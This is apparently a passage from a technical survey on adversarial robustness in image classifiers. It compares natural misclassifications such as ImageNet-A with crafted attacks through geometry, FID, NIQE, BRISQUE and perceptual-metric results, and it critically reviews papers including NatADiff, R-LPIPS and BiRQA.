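The geometry also explains how a classifier can pass every test with random noise and still fail under attack. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, model two labels as balls of radius 1, with centres 2ε apart and a flat boundary halfway between them. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre. Almost every image is therefore on the correct side of the boundary and about ε away from it. In this model, the gradient points straight at the boundary, so a gradient-based attack finds the shortest path to it.

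For a single image at distance ε, the probability that noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ changes the label is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For an image with n = 268,203 values, noise 100 times as long as the attack succeeds less than once in a million tries. The upper bound on its success rate reaches 30% only when the noise is about 518 (√n) times as long as the attack.

Sutton and colleagues tested this on real networks. For each image, they looked for the smallest step along the gradient that caused an error. If they found one, they applied 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as that step to the image. They then counted the images on which at least one random perturbation caused an error. The figures for the three small collections are medians over two-label tasks.

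| Test images | Values per image | Attack succeeds | Noise up to 2 times | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not run | not run | 2.5% |
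| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not run | not run | 1.4% |

The small share of errors on the large images fits the theory, although the networks and tasks differ too. But the figures for the small images are far above what a flat boundary at distance ε allows. For CIFAR-10, noise 10 times as long as the attack should succeed on about 1 image in 30,000, even with 2,000 tries. The observed figures are probably higher because the attack followed a single straight line and often missed the nearest error. If the true distance were only 60% of the distance it found, one success in 2,000 tries would be normal. The experiment confirms that noise is much less efficient than an attack, but it isn't a precise test of the √n rule.

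The result changes if there is no gap between the labels. Sutton and colleagues also model this case, using two half-balls that touch along their flat sides. A typical image then lies so close to the boundary that noise of a fixed length causes errors at a rate that stays steady as the number of dimensions grows. This case resembles the flickering scenes in the pen experiment.

Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately improved resistance to attacks, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement and a large loss of accuracy. Their networks and tasks differ, but the flat-boundary relation suggests that any benefit should be modest. Reducing the error rate under noise from 1% to 0.01% moves the boundary only from 2.33σ to 3.72σ. The relation does not cover other natural changes. In Ford and colleagues' tests, the network trained on attacks did better under noise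 and blur but fell from about 86% to 55% accuracy under the most severe change in contrast.

### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues try to explain why the nearest error is so close. They estimate the dimension of the set of all images to which a network assigns a given label with high confidence, usually above 90%. On CIFAR-10, this set extends in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions for an ordinary network, while photographs with the same label extend in only 10 to 20. On ImageNet, the set extends in more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and the photographs in about 20. The volume of a set tends to grow exponentially with its dimension, so the network assigns the label to vastly more images than a person would. The researchers call this exponential misalignment and argue that a set filling so much of the space must pass close to every image.

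They illustrate the argument with a set in the shape of an ellipsoid with D′ dimensions in a space of D. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is roughly

(D − D′)/6 + max(0, √(D′/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. For images with 3,072 values, they report that the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions, which means a distance of 22 shrinks to 7. The model gets the direction right but not the scale, since Ford and colleagues found an error only 0.159 from a photograph of this size.

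The theory predicts that when a network's sets have fewer dimensions, the network will be harder to attack and random images will lie farther from the sets. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed both correlations across 18 networks that varied widely in their resistance to attacks. Even the most resistant networks had sets with about 250 dimensions by one measure. They measured the distances from random noise, but a check using photographs instead gave similar, slightly smaller values.

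These correlations don't show that a higher number of dimensions causes the shorter distance. The set of images on one side of a flat boundary extends in all n dimensions however far away the boundary is, so dimension alone can't determine distance. Both measurements also come from the same procedure, which starts with noise that varies in every dimension. If a short move is enough to reach the set, the finished images keep nearly all of that variation, so a short distance can produce a high estimate of the dimension, as well as the reverse.

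The theory also does not predict how far away camera errors are. It concerns the distance to the nearest error, which varies between networks, while the √n rule concerns how much longer random noise must be to reach it.

### From distance to failure rate

A crafted distance estimates how far away the nearest error lies, and a natural distance describes how much the camera or scene changes the image, but neither is a failure rate. For a flat boundary, the failure rate is Φ(−d/s), where d is the crafted distance and s is the standard deviation of the natural perturbation's component along the crafted direction. The table shows three cases with the same natural distance of 2.87, which corresponds to sensor noise of 1 level in each frame.

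| Crafted distance | Type of natural change | s | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | Independent noise | 0.0055 | Practically zero |
| 0.01 | Independent noise | 0.0055 | 3.6% |
| 0.32 | Change with a tenth of its length in the crafted direction | 0.29 | 13% |

With a crafted distance of 0.32, the failure rate can be practically zero or 13%, even when both distances are the same. To estimate the rate, an experimenter therefore has to measure s from a set of ordinary frames, including correctly classified ones. The result applies only to that scene and covers only one boundary, so errors with other labels can make the true rate higher.

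## Measuring errors that have no original image

Because a photograph in ImageNet-A has no reference image, pixel distances and full-reference scores don't apply to it. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) defines a constrained adversarial example as a misclassified image made by adding a perturbation of at most ε to a natural image. A perturbation of zero fits this definition, which means every natural error is a constrained example at distance 0. But this is the distance from a misclassified image to itself, so it can't be compared with an attack's distance from a correctly classified image.

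Researchers instead score the image on its own, compare whole sets of images, or look for the most similar image in the training data.

### The selection of ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out those that overlap or differ only slightly, so that confusing any two would be a serious mistake. They downloaded photographs that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had labelled, and ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often the same confusion could appear, then hand-picked clear photographs that each showed only one class.

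The collection has 7,500 photographs, including 80 of dragonflies. Those 80 were selected from 81,413 dragonfly photographs, of which 8,925 passed the networks' filter and 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated confusions. These counts don't measure how often a classifier fails. Even the 11% of dragonfly photographs that passed the first filter isn't an error rate, because the filter removes photographs that the networks misclassify on only some crops and keeps correctly classified ones that a user had mislabelled.

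A new ResNet-50 that played no part in the filtering correctly classified 2.17% of the images in ImageNet-A. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. Training on attacked images lowered the network's accuracy to 1.68%, so resistance to small perturbations didn't carry over to these errors. Using ten times as much training data instead raised accuracy to 11.41%. The best result in the paper was 28.2%, from DeiT-base, an early vision transformer.

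These figures are historical and don't indicate how a current model would do. Photographs stay in ImageNet-A even when a newer model classifies them correctly, so an experimenter studying a current classifier's natural errors should first run it on the collection and keep only the photographs it gets wrong.

### Scoring one image on its own

NIQE and BRISQUE rely on a regularity in photographs. Take a pixel's brightness I, and let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of brightness in a small area around it. The normalised value is

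(I − m) / (s + 1).

A pixel of 120 in an area with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 9 has a normalised value of 2. Across an undistorted photograph, these values roughly follow a bell curve. Noise, blur and compression change the shape of the curve and how neighbouring values vary together.

BRISQUE summarises these shapes in 36 numbers, 18 at each of two resolutions, and a model trained on human ratings converts them into a quality score. NIQE uses the same kind of numbers but no ratings. It collects them from patches of many good photographs and from patches of the test image, then computes

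NIQE = √[(ν₁ − ν₂)ᵀ ((Σ₁ + Σ₂)/2)⁻¹ (ν₁ − ν₂)],

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the two averages and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the numbers vary. The formula measures the gap between the averages in units of their normal variation. Lower scores are better for both NIQE and BRISQUE.

Neither score is sensitive enough to detect the faintest attacks. The Carlini-Wagner images of the pen differ from their references by about a third of a level per value, which shifts a normalised value by only 0.03 in the area described above. Webcam noise of 1 level shifts a normalised value by 0.1, but every frame contains that noise. The reference, the next frame and the attacked copy should therefore have nearly the same NIQE.

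The scores also don't depend on the label. Hendrycks and colleagues chose clear pictures for ImageNet-A, so its photographs may well score like any others, even if they show, say, a dragonfly on an odd background.

### Comparing sets with FID

The Fréchet inception distance, FID, compares two sets of images. Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, converts each image into 2,048 features. For each set, μ is the list of average features and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. The score is

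FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, this becomes (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². Lower values mean more similar sets.

Hendrycks and colleagues report an FID of 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test photographs, and one of 50.40 between ImageNet-A and the validation photographs. They take this as evidence that ImageNet-A comes from a very different distribution.

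Slightly altered photographs can have a far better FID than these genuine ones. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in ordinary photographs, and an attack randomly raises or lowers it by 0.2 in each image. The mean stays at 0, the standard deviation rises to 1.02, and the FID is 0.0004, even if every image fools the classifier. A set of genuine photographs with a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation as the ordinary ones has an FID of 4. Changes that differ from image to image largely cancel in the averages, but an unusual viewpoint or background shared by many photographs shifts them.

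FID is also insensitive to real attacks. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) alter photographs while a diffusion model reconstructs them, using the classifier's scores to guide the changes. When they raised the limit on the changes from 0.02 to 0.1, the classifiers' accuracy fell from 78.9% to 22.4%, but FID rose only from 57.7 to 59.9. The unaltered photographs had an FID of 57.8.

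The last figure, an FID of 57.8 for ordinary ImageNet photographs, is far higher than the 0.99 that Hendrycks and colleagues measured between two sets of them. The likely reason is sample size, because Chen and colleagues used 1,000 photographs, while ImageNet's validation and test sets have 50,000 and 100,000. A small sample gives a poor estimate of a covariance matrix with 2,048 rows, and the resulting errors raise FID instead of cancelling out.

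A simple model roughly estimates the size of this effect. It assumes 2,048 independent features with equal variance and a reference set large enough that its statistics are exact. The table shows the expected FID of a random sample from the *same* distribution, as a share of the features' total variance.

| Images in the sample | Expected FID |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69% |
| 2,000 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 5% |
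| 50,000 | 1% |

Small sets still score worse, although correlations between real features reduce the effect. Someone who ignored sample size could conclude from the published figures that ordinary photographs (57.8) are less like ImageNet than ImageNet-A is (50.40).

Preprocessing can also change the score. Images usually must be resized for Inception v3, and a resizing method that blurs them changes the features of the whole set in a similar way. JPEG compression has the same effect if only one set is compressed. The mix of classes matters too, because ImageNet-A covers 200 classes and a general ImageNet sample covers 1,000. The best control is a random set of ordinary photographs of the same size as the set under test, with the same classes, resizing and file format. Its FID shows how much of the score is unrelated to the errors.

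### Distance to the nearest training image

An experimenter can also measure how unusual a single photograph is by comparing its features with those of every training image:

D(x) = the smallest ‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖ over all training images x_i,

where φ(x) is the list of features that a chosen network computes for image x. This requires the training images, which the developer of a model may not have published. ImageNet has about 1.28 million of them, so storing 2,048 features for each takes around 10 gigabytes.

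The method assumes that images with similar content have similar features and that a given distance means the same thing in every class, but neither assumption holds exactly. One class may contain near-duplicates and so have tiny distances, while another may be so varied that ordinary members lie far apart. Adding more training images can only shorten the distance. The raw distance therefore means little until the experimenter compares it with the distances for correctly classified test photographs of the same class.

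The choice of network matters even more. If φ comes from the classifier that made the error, the photograph will tend to lie near training images of the wrong class, because the classifier computed the wrong label from those same features. The distance to the nearest image of the correct class is also worth recording. Suppose a misclassified dragonfly is 12 units from the nearest dragonfly and 9 from the nearest image of any other class, while correctly classified dragonflies are typically 8 from the nearest other dragonfly. The photograph is then unusual for a dragonfly, at least in this network's feature space.

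Feature distance can also rank images in the opposite order from pixel distance. An attack can move an image's features a long way with a tiny change in pixels, so an attacked photograph that looks ordinary might be farther from the training images in feature space than an ImageNet-A photograph is. As with LPIPS, the features should at least come from a network other than the one under attack.

### How NatADiff generates errors

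NatADiff generates new images meant to resemble natural errors. Collins and colleagues based it on the observation that such errors often contain features associated with the wrong class. For example, a classifier may label a school bus beside a snowbank as a snowplough.

The method begins with random noise, which a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, gradually turns into a picture. At each step the model predicts the noise to remove, once without a prompt (ε), once with a prompt naming the true class (ε_true), and once with a prompt naming both classes (ε_both). NatADiff combines the predictions as

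ε + (1 − μ)ω(ε_true − ε) + μρ(ε_both − ε).

Here ω and ρ set the strength of the prompts, and μ sets how much the wrong class contributes. Collins and colleagues use μ = 0.2, so when ω and ρ are equal, the true class has four times the weight of the combined prompt.

Later in the process, the method also uses the attacked classifier's gradient to nudge the picture towards the wrong label. It first averages the classifier's scores over several transformed copies of the picture. Faint pixel patterns often stop fooling the classifier after a crop or rotation, so averaging favours visible features of the wrong class. At some steps, the method adds noise back and repeats the denoising, which helps repair flaws.

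In a test, 22 people saw the true class in 91% of the pictures, the wrong class in 7%, and neither in 2%, so the remaining 9% were not clear errors by the classifier. Raising μ to 0.5 fooled more classifiers, but some pictures then showed both objects or only the wrong one.

Collins and colleagues compute the FID between these pictures and ImageNet-A to support the claim that the pictures resemble natural errors. The table gives the results for attacks on ResNet-50. "Classifier guidance" is an earlier method that also generates pictures from scratch, while DiffAttack and ACA alter existing photographs. The wrong label is either random or the one whose name is closest in meaning to the true label.

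| Images | FID to ImageNet validation | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| DiffAttack | 64.1 | 76.8 |
| ACA | 65.0 | 77.9 |
| Classifier guidance, random label | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| Classifier guidance, similar label | 50.2 | 92.7 |
| NatADiff, random label | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar label | 51.4 | 95.9 |

With random labels, NatADiff is much closer to ImageNet-A than classifier guidance is. With similar labels, it is slightly farther from ImageNet-A than classifier guidance is, and also farther than the unaltered photographs are. Across the three classifiers Collins and colleagues attacked, NatADiff beats classifier guidance in four of six comparisons, so the evidence for their claim is mixed.

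DiffAttack does as well as NatADiff with random labels, although it only edits ordinary photographs. Collins and colleagues say this is because the original photographs were already close to ImageNet-A, but those photographs score 94.7 in their table, which contradicts this. The edits more likely moved the photographs' features towards ImageNet-A, but FID can't show whether they did so by adding misleading content or by degrading the picture.

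The combined prompt, the distinctive part of NatADiff, also has little effect on FID to ImageNet-A, which was 78.9 without the prompt and 77.3 at μ = 0.2. Leaving out the transformed copies raised the FID to 81.7.

Sample size may have distorted the table too. Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 pictures per run, whereas DiffAttack and ACA alter a set of apparently 1,000 photographs. This could explain why generated pictures score 48.9 against ImageNet while real photographs score 58.0.

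### A reference in name only

Chen and colleagues include NatADiff in a table of full-reference scores. With DiffAttack, the attacked image and the clean photograph show the same scene, but NatADiff receives only a class label, so its picture of a tank and the clean photograph of a tank show two different tanks. Chen and colleagues state this in a note to the table.

| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | DISTS |
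|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 22.51 | 0.664 | 0.143 | 0.155 |
| NatADiff | 9.06 | 0.179 | 0.738 | 0.410 |

NatADiff's PSNR of 9.06 decibels is about what one would expect from unrelated pictures. It corresponds to a typical difference of 90 levels per value, and two images of independent random values, spread evenly from 0 to 255, would have a PSNR of 7.8 decibels. Two genuine photographs of different tanks could score just as badly, but a reader who missed the note would think that NatADiff had badly damaged its images.

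The same mistake is possible with natural errors. Pairing an ImageNet-A dragonfly with a correctly classified dragonfly gives a valid L2 distance, but that distance mostly reflects differences in the insects, backgrounds and camera angles.

### Spotting crafted images without the original

A system that receives an image from outside usually has no original to compare it with, so a no-reference score could serve as a warning. Harguess, Miclat and Raheema (2017), in *Using image quality metrics to identify adversarial imagery for deep learning networks*, investigated this by comparing several databases of adversarial images with popular image-classification databases. They were looking for both adversarial images and poor-quality images that might fool a network, but a bad score alone doesn't distinguish the two. Differences between databases can also come from their sources or file formats,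 so a stricter test compares each attacked image with its own original.

Newer results show how unreliable such a warning could be. Collins et al. and Chen et al. scored some of the same attacks, and the table shows the averages. The figures from Collins et al. are for attacks on ResNet-50, with random labels for NatADiff. Those from Chen et al. are averages over nine attacked networks, with all images at 224 by 224 pixels.

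| Images | NIQE, Collins | NIQE, Chen | BRISQUE, Collins | BRISQUE, Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 4.6 | 5.64 | 18.1 | 17.58 |
| DiffAttack | 5.7 | 5.83 | 17.7 | 18.00 |
| ACA | 6.8 | 7.52 | 24.4 | 26.47 |
| NatADiff | 4.8 | 6.74 | 12.3 | 18.06 |

ACA stands out in both papers. NatADiff has a better NIQE than DiffAttack in one paper and a worse one in the other, perhaps because the papers used different image sizes or attacked different networks. Even the NIQE of the unaltered photographs differs by a full point between the papers, so a threshold from one would not work in the other.

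Some attacked images also score better than real photographs. Images from one of Chen and colleagues' attacks have an average NIQE of 5.19, compared with 5.64 for the originals. The diffusion model may be removing noise or compression artefacts from the photographs. A detector that flags high NIQE scores would flag the originals more often than the attacked images.

The detection rate depends on the spread of the scores as well as their averages. If both groups follow normal distributions with standard deviation s and their averages differ by Δ, a random attacked image scores higher than a random original with probability Φ(Δ/(s√2)). Using s = 1 as an illustration, the NIQE averages from Chen and colleagues give 91% for ACA, 55% for DiffAttack and 38% for the attack that improves the score, compared with 50% for guessing.

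Attackers can also improve an image's score. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, modify existing attacks so that fewer pixel changes reach the allowed limit. At a limit of 16 levels, this improved NIQE by 14% on average, and the attacks fooled classifiers at least as often as before. The modification doesn't use NIQE, so an attack designed to lower it directly might improve the score further.

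### Comparisons that remain possible

Researchers can still compare natural and crafted errors by how many classifiers they fool, since this requires only labels. In tests by Collins and colleagues, ViT-H, a large vision transformer, misclassified 10.9% of the unaltered photographs. It misclassified almost the same share of PGD images crafted against ResNet-50 (10.5%), but 36.8% of NatADiff images with random labels and 45.3% of those with similar labels. ImageNet-A photographs also fool networks that were not used to select them, so NatADiff images are closer to them in this respect than PGD images are. However, some of NatADiff's success comes from images that no longer show the true class or that confuse two similar dog breeds.

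Researchers can use no-reference scores and FID to check whether natural errors differ from ordinary photographs in quality or content, if the control set matches the errors in size, classes and processing. They can check crafted images the same way.

An experimenter can also create a reference by searching for the smallest change that corrects a misclassified photograph, as Rozsa and colleagues did with faces. The experimenter can then compare this change with the smallest one that makes the classifier get a correctly classified photograph wrong, since both measure the distance to the decision boundary. ImageNet-A is a biased sample for this comparison because its 15% confidence limit removed many photographs close to the boundary.

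Video sometimes provides a real reference image. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a video of a swimming alligator in which the predicted label changed erratically from frame to frame, including to "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". If the classifier labels a neighbouring frame correctly, that frame can serve as the reference, and the methods for camera pairs apply.

For a photograph with no such neighbour, nobody can measure its distance from a correct version or whether a viewer would have noticed the change. An FID of 50 or a NIQE of 5 can't be converted into an L2 distance, so ImageNet-A can't be used to check whether the gap Pedraza and colleagues found for the pen also exists in other scenes.

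## Where equal scores hide different changes

If a white dot one pixel wide moves across a black RGB image, two pixels change, the one it leaves and the one it reaches. With pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale, the L2 distance is √6, or about 2.4, whether the dot moves by one pixel or by two hundred. A viewer would struggle to see the one-pixel move but could easily see the longer one.

Every distance and quality score gives the same value to some very different changes. This affects comparisons of natural and crafted errors because a camera and an attack alter images in different ways. Equal scores may then come from changes that differ in visibility, meaning or effect on a classifier.

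### Large distance, same picture

The extreme case is a sideways shift of one pixel in the one-pixel stripes from the first section. It produces the largest possible L∞ and L2 distances (the L2 distance is 518 for images of 299 by 299 pixels) and a PSNR of 0 decibels. Borji (2022) says more generally, in the opinion essay *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, that slight shifts and rotations are almost impossible to see but can cause a large Lp distance.

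The L2 distance produced by a shift depends on how steeply the brightness changes. If neighbouring pixels typically differ by 5 levels, a shift of one pixel changes each value by about 5 levels, for an L2 distance of 10.2. The webcam frames that Pedraza and colleagues measured were 2.65 to 3.97 from their references. A shift of only 0.26 to 0.39 pixels would produce the same distances in a picture with 5-level differences between neighbouring pixels. Rotating an image of this size by one degree leaves the centre in place but moves the corners by 3.7 pixels.

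Movement usually shows in the difference image as outlines around objects, whereas independent sensor noise looks like an even grain. A more reliable test is to shift one frame by small steps in each direction and recompute the distance each time. If the distance is smallest at a nonzero shift, something moved.

The experimenter can align the frames and report the distance before and after. But shifting a frame by a fraction of a pixel requires interpolation, which also smooths the noise. Averaging neighbouring pixels for a half-pixel shift lowers the noise floor between two frames by about 13%, even if nothing moved. The correctly classified control frames therefore need the same interpolation.

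Alignment can also remove the cause of the error. Borji notes that deep networks perform surprisingly poorly under shifts, rotations and changes of scale. The experimenter should also run the classifier on the aligned frame. If the error disappears, the movement may have caused it, though the smoothing may also have corrected it.

*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) describes several full-reference scores designed to tolerate small movements. CW-SSIM, a variant of SSIM, compares the phases of wave patterns, which shift together when an object moves slightly. E-LPIPS averages LPIPS over randomly transformed copies of the images. ST-LPIPS, which Ghildyal and Liu developed, changes parts of the LPIPS network to make it less sensitive to misalignment.

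PIM, another of these scores, is trained on consecutive video frames without human ratings. This training presumably leads it to rate neighbouring frames as similar, which makes it a questionable choice for comparing camera frames with attacks. It could rate the natural errors as smaller changes than the attacks for that reason alone.

Transport distances, such as the earth mover's distance, treat brightness like sand and measure the work needed to turn one picture into the other. Moving the white dot by 50 pixels takes 50 times as much work as moving it by one, so this distance separates the two cases that L2 scores equally. It doesn't help with the stripes, though. Shifting them by one pixel takes about 32 times as much work as adding noise that alternately raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by 8 levels, and the L2 distance is also about 32 times as large. Transport distances also require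 both pictures to have the same total brightness, so lighting flicker must be corrected before they are compared.

### Small distance, different content

Suppose a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels shows a traffic light whose lamps are each 9 pixels square. When the light changes from red to green, 81 red values fall from 255 to 0 and 81 green values rise from 0 to 255. With pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, the L2 distance is √162, or about 12.7. An attack that changes every value in the photograph by 8 of the original 255 levels has a larger L2 distance, about 16.2, but leaves the light red.

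An L∞ limit of 8 levels rules out the change of signal but allows other changes of content. If a boat in fog is 16 levels darker than the water around it, an attacker can erase the boat by making it 8 levels lighter and the water 8 levels darker. With a limit of 16 levels, an attacker can erase anything that differs from its surroundings by up to 32 levels.

The usual definition of an adversarial example, given in the first section, does not account for this possibility because it is based on the assumption that the correct label stays the same. If the correct label changes, a classifier that labels the altered image correctly counts as fooled. Training a classifier to keep the same label for every change within the limit would then teach it to ignore the colour of the traffic light.

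Borji proposes a definition without a distance. If f is the classifier and g(x) is the correct answer for image x, then x′ is an adversarial example when

g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ f(x),

provided that the classifier was right about x. He adds that g should come from experts or physical measurements and not from the average person.

This failure is easy to spot when a "wrong" label makes sense for the altered image. Researchers can check for it by showing people the altered image alone and asking what it contains, as the SCOOTER definition requires. Borji also suggests plotting accuracy against perturbation size for both people and classifiers, well into the range of visible changes. If people's accuracy starts to fall at a certain size, some images beyond that point no longer clearly show the original class. But even if people are right about 98% of the images at a given size, the content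 of the other 2% may have changed.

The pen comparison hardly has this problem. At an L2 distance of 0.7, the squared changes add up to 0.49, less than half of what a single colour value contributes by going from 0 to 255. A change that small could not make a viewer see a revolver instead of a pen. The risk is much greater for fixed-budget attacks with large limits and for unrestricted attacks.

### Perceptual scores that change without a visible cause

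Ghildyal and Liu tested whether imperceptible noise can overturn the results of perceptual scores. Each item in their dataset had a reference image, two distorted versions, and five people's choices of which version looked closer to the reference. They kept the 12,227 of 36,344 items on which all five people agreed, and shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels.

Each attack took the version that a score rated as closer and perturbed it until the score rated it as farther. FGSM could change each value by up to about 6.4 levels and PGD by up to 3.8. A third attack changed only one pixel and needed only the score's output. The table shows how often each attack reversed a rating that had agreed with people's judgments. WaDIQaM-FR is a learned score that compares features from a neural network.

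| Score | Agreed with people at first | Reversed by FGSM | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 80% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83% | 87% | 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 90% | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91% | 27% | 21% | 67% |

Successful PGD attacks on LPIPS with AlexNet typically changed each pixel value by 1.3 levels. Two camera frames of the same scene, each with sensor noise of 1 level, differ by 1.4 levels. So a perturbation no larger than ordinary camera noise can reverse an LPIPS rating if an attacker chooses its direction. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that the perturbations were imperceptible and did not test this on other viewers.

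By the triangle inequality, a perturbation can't change an image's L2 distance from the reference by more than the perturbation's own L2 length. The attack can therefore reverse which of the two versions L2 rates as closer to the reference only when their distances from it are almost equal. Learned scores such as LPIPS have no comparably tight limit, because a small change in pixels can cause a large change in the network's features.

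An attack on a classifier isn't aimed at the quality score, so it poses a less direct danger to an experimenter comparing it with camera noise. But attacks can carry over from one network to another. Ghildyal and Liu also attacked the AlexNet version of LPIPS by displacing pixels slightly instead of changing their values. They kept 2,726 successfully attacked images whose changes they could not see and scored them with other metrics. The table again includes only ratings that matched people's judgments before the attack.

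| Score | Reversed by displaced pixels | Reversed after 20 added steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 4% | 12% |
| SSIM | 4% | 26% |
| CW-SSIM | 2% | 10% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 6% | 43% |
| DISTS | 6% | 33% |
| E-LPIPS | 21% | 33% |
| PIM-1 | 31% | 39% |
| ST-LPIPS (AlexNet) | 4% | 13% |

PIM-1 and E-LPIPS did worst against the displaced pixels, although both tolerate ordinary small movements. A metric that tolerates accidental shifts may therefore still fail on shifts an attacker chooses. ST-LPIPS did much better, and its judgments matched people's on 91% of the original images.

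A comparison is vulnerable to this problem if a learned score, such as LPIPS, differs sharply between two perturbations of the same size while simpler scores barely differ. The experimenter can check by reversing the sign of random parts of the crafted perturbation, which keeps the size of every change but destroys the chosen direction. If LPIPS falls steeply, much of its original value came from direction. But reversing signs also changes the texture of the noise, so part of the fall may reflect a real difference in visibility.

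### Can a score resist attack?

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) retrained LPIPS on attacked images. At each step, an attack altered one of the two distorted images, and training adjusted the feature weights so that the score still predicted people's choices.

In one experiment, they attacked ordinary LPIPS by changing each pixel value by at most 0.05. Nearly all the altered photographs then had an LPIPS score above 0.5, where people can see a difference according to earlier work they cite. They call the changes nearly imperceptible, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as another limit in the paper suggests, 0.05 is almost 13 levels on the 0–255 scale. In the side-by-side tests described earlier, people noticed most attacks with a limit of only 8 levels. The high LPIPS scores may exaggerate the changes, but they aren't clearly wrong to indicate a visible difference.

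R-LPIPS stayed well below 0.5 for the same photographs, even when Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked it directly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 0.5 is a threshold for LPIPS and the two scores may have different scales. If R-LPIPS generally produces smaller numbers, it will stay below 0.5 for visible changes too.

Agreement with people's choices is a fairer test because it doesn't depend on the metric's scale. For distortions produced by neural networks, an attack of up to 8 levels on one image lowered LPIPS's agreement from 83.5% to 70.0% and R-LPIPS's from 83.0% to 75.2%. R-LPIPS's advantage under attack was smaller for most other distortions, and for images with artificial colour it did slightly worse than LPIPS, at 58.0% against 58.7%.

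The difference in scale also complicates the last experiment by Ghazanfari and colleagues, who attacked a classifier trained to withstand LPIPS-limited attacks. One attack lowered the classifier's accuracy to 26.6% with an LPIPS limit of 0.5 and to 4.3% with an R-LPIPS limit of 0.5. They conclude that R-LPIPS produces stronger attacks, but the R-LPIPS limit may simply allow larger changes.

The more recent *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) reports greater resistance. Its metric uses a small neural network to combine four hand-designed comparisons: SSIM, local detail, colour difference and local texture. The paper also proposes training with clean "anchor" images. If people rated an attacked image between two anchors, training penalises the network for rating that image outside the range of its own ratings for those anchors.

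The table gives rank correlations with human ratings on a collection of distorted photographs. The attacks could change each value by up to 8 levels and used full knowledge of the score. AutoAttack is a standard combination of attacks. Gushchin and colleagues trained their own version of R-LPIPS for the comparison.

| Score | No attack | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.893 | 0.542 | 0.260 | 0.239 |
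| R-LPIPS | 0.858 | 0.570 | 0.327 | 0.266 |
| LPIPS with anchors | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.578 | 0.532 |
| TOPIQ | 0.938 | 0.524 | 0.284 | 0.269 |
| TOPIQ with anchors | 0.911 | 0.847 | 0.584 | 0.576 |
| BiRQA | 0.954 | 0.568 | 0.295 | 0.350 |
| BiRQA with anchors | 0.941 | 0.832 | 0.610 | 0.597 |

Most of the gain comes from the training method, which more than doubles even LPIPS's correlation under AutoAttack. BiRQA trained without it is nearly as easy to attack as the older scores. R-LPIPS hardly improves on LPIPS in this test.

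Gushchin and colleagues also prove a limit on the error. In their example, with ratings from 0 to 10, no attacked image in a training batch gets a rating that differs from the human one by more than 0.45 points. The proof assumes that the anchors cover the range of ratings closely and that the training penalty is small. It covers only images in the batch, not new images or stronger attacks.

Even the best score in the table falls from 0.941 to 0.597 under AutoAttack. Part of that fall could be legitimate, because the human ratings are for the images before the attack. A change of 8 levels is often visible, so viewers might rate some of the attacked images differently. A robust score is a useful addition to a comparison, but it can't replace a check with viewers.

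### An attack that lowers one score

An attack that minimises a score favours both images that resemble the reference and images whose difference from it the score underestimates. Suppose an attack can choose from 100 candidates that people would find equally altered, and the score's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1 point. The lowest of the 100 scores will typically be about 2.5 points too low. A real attack searches far more images and follows the score's gradient, so it can exploit errors that random candidates would rarely show.

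A second score can reveal this bias if it makes different errors. If its errors are unrelated to the first score's, its average for the chosen images will be about right. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.8 and the same spread, the second score will also be about 2 points too low. A result for LPIPS with VGG therefore adds little to a result for LPIPS with AlexNet, while VIF or a test with viewers could add a lot.

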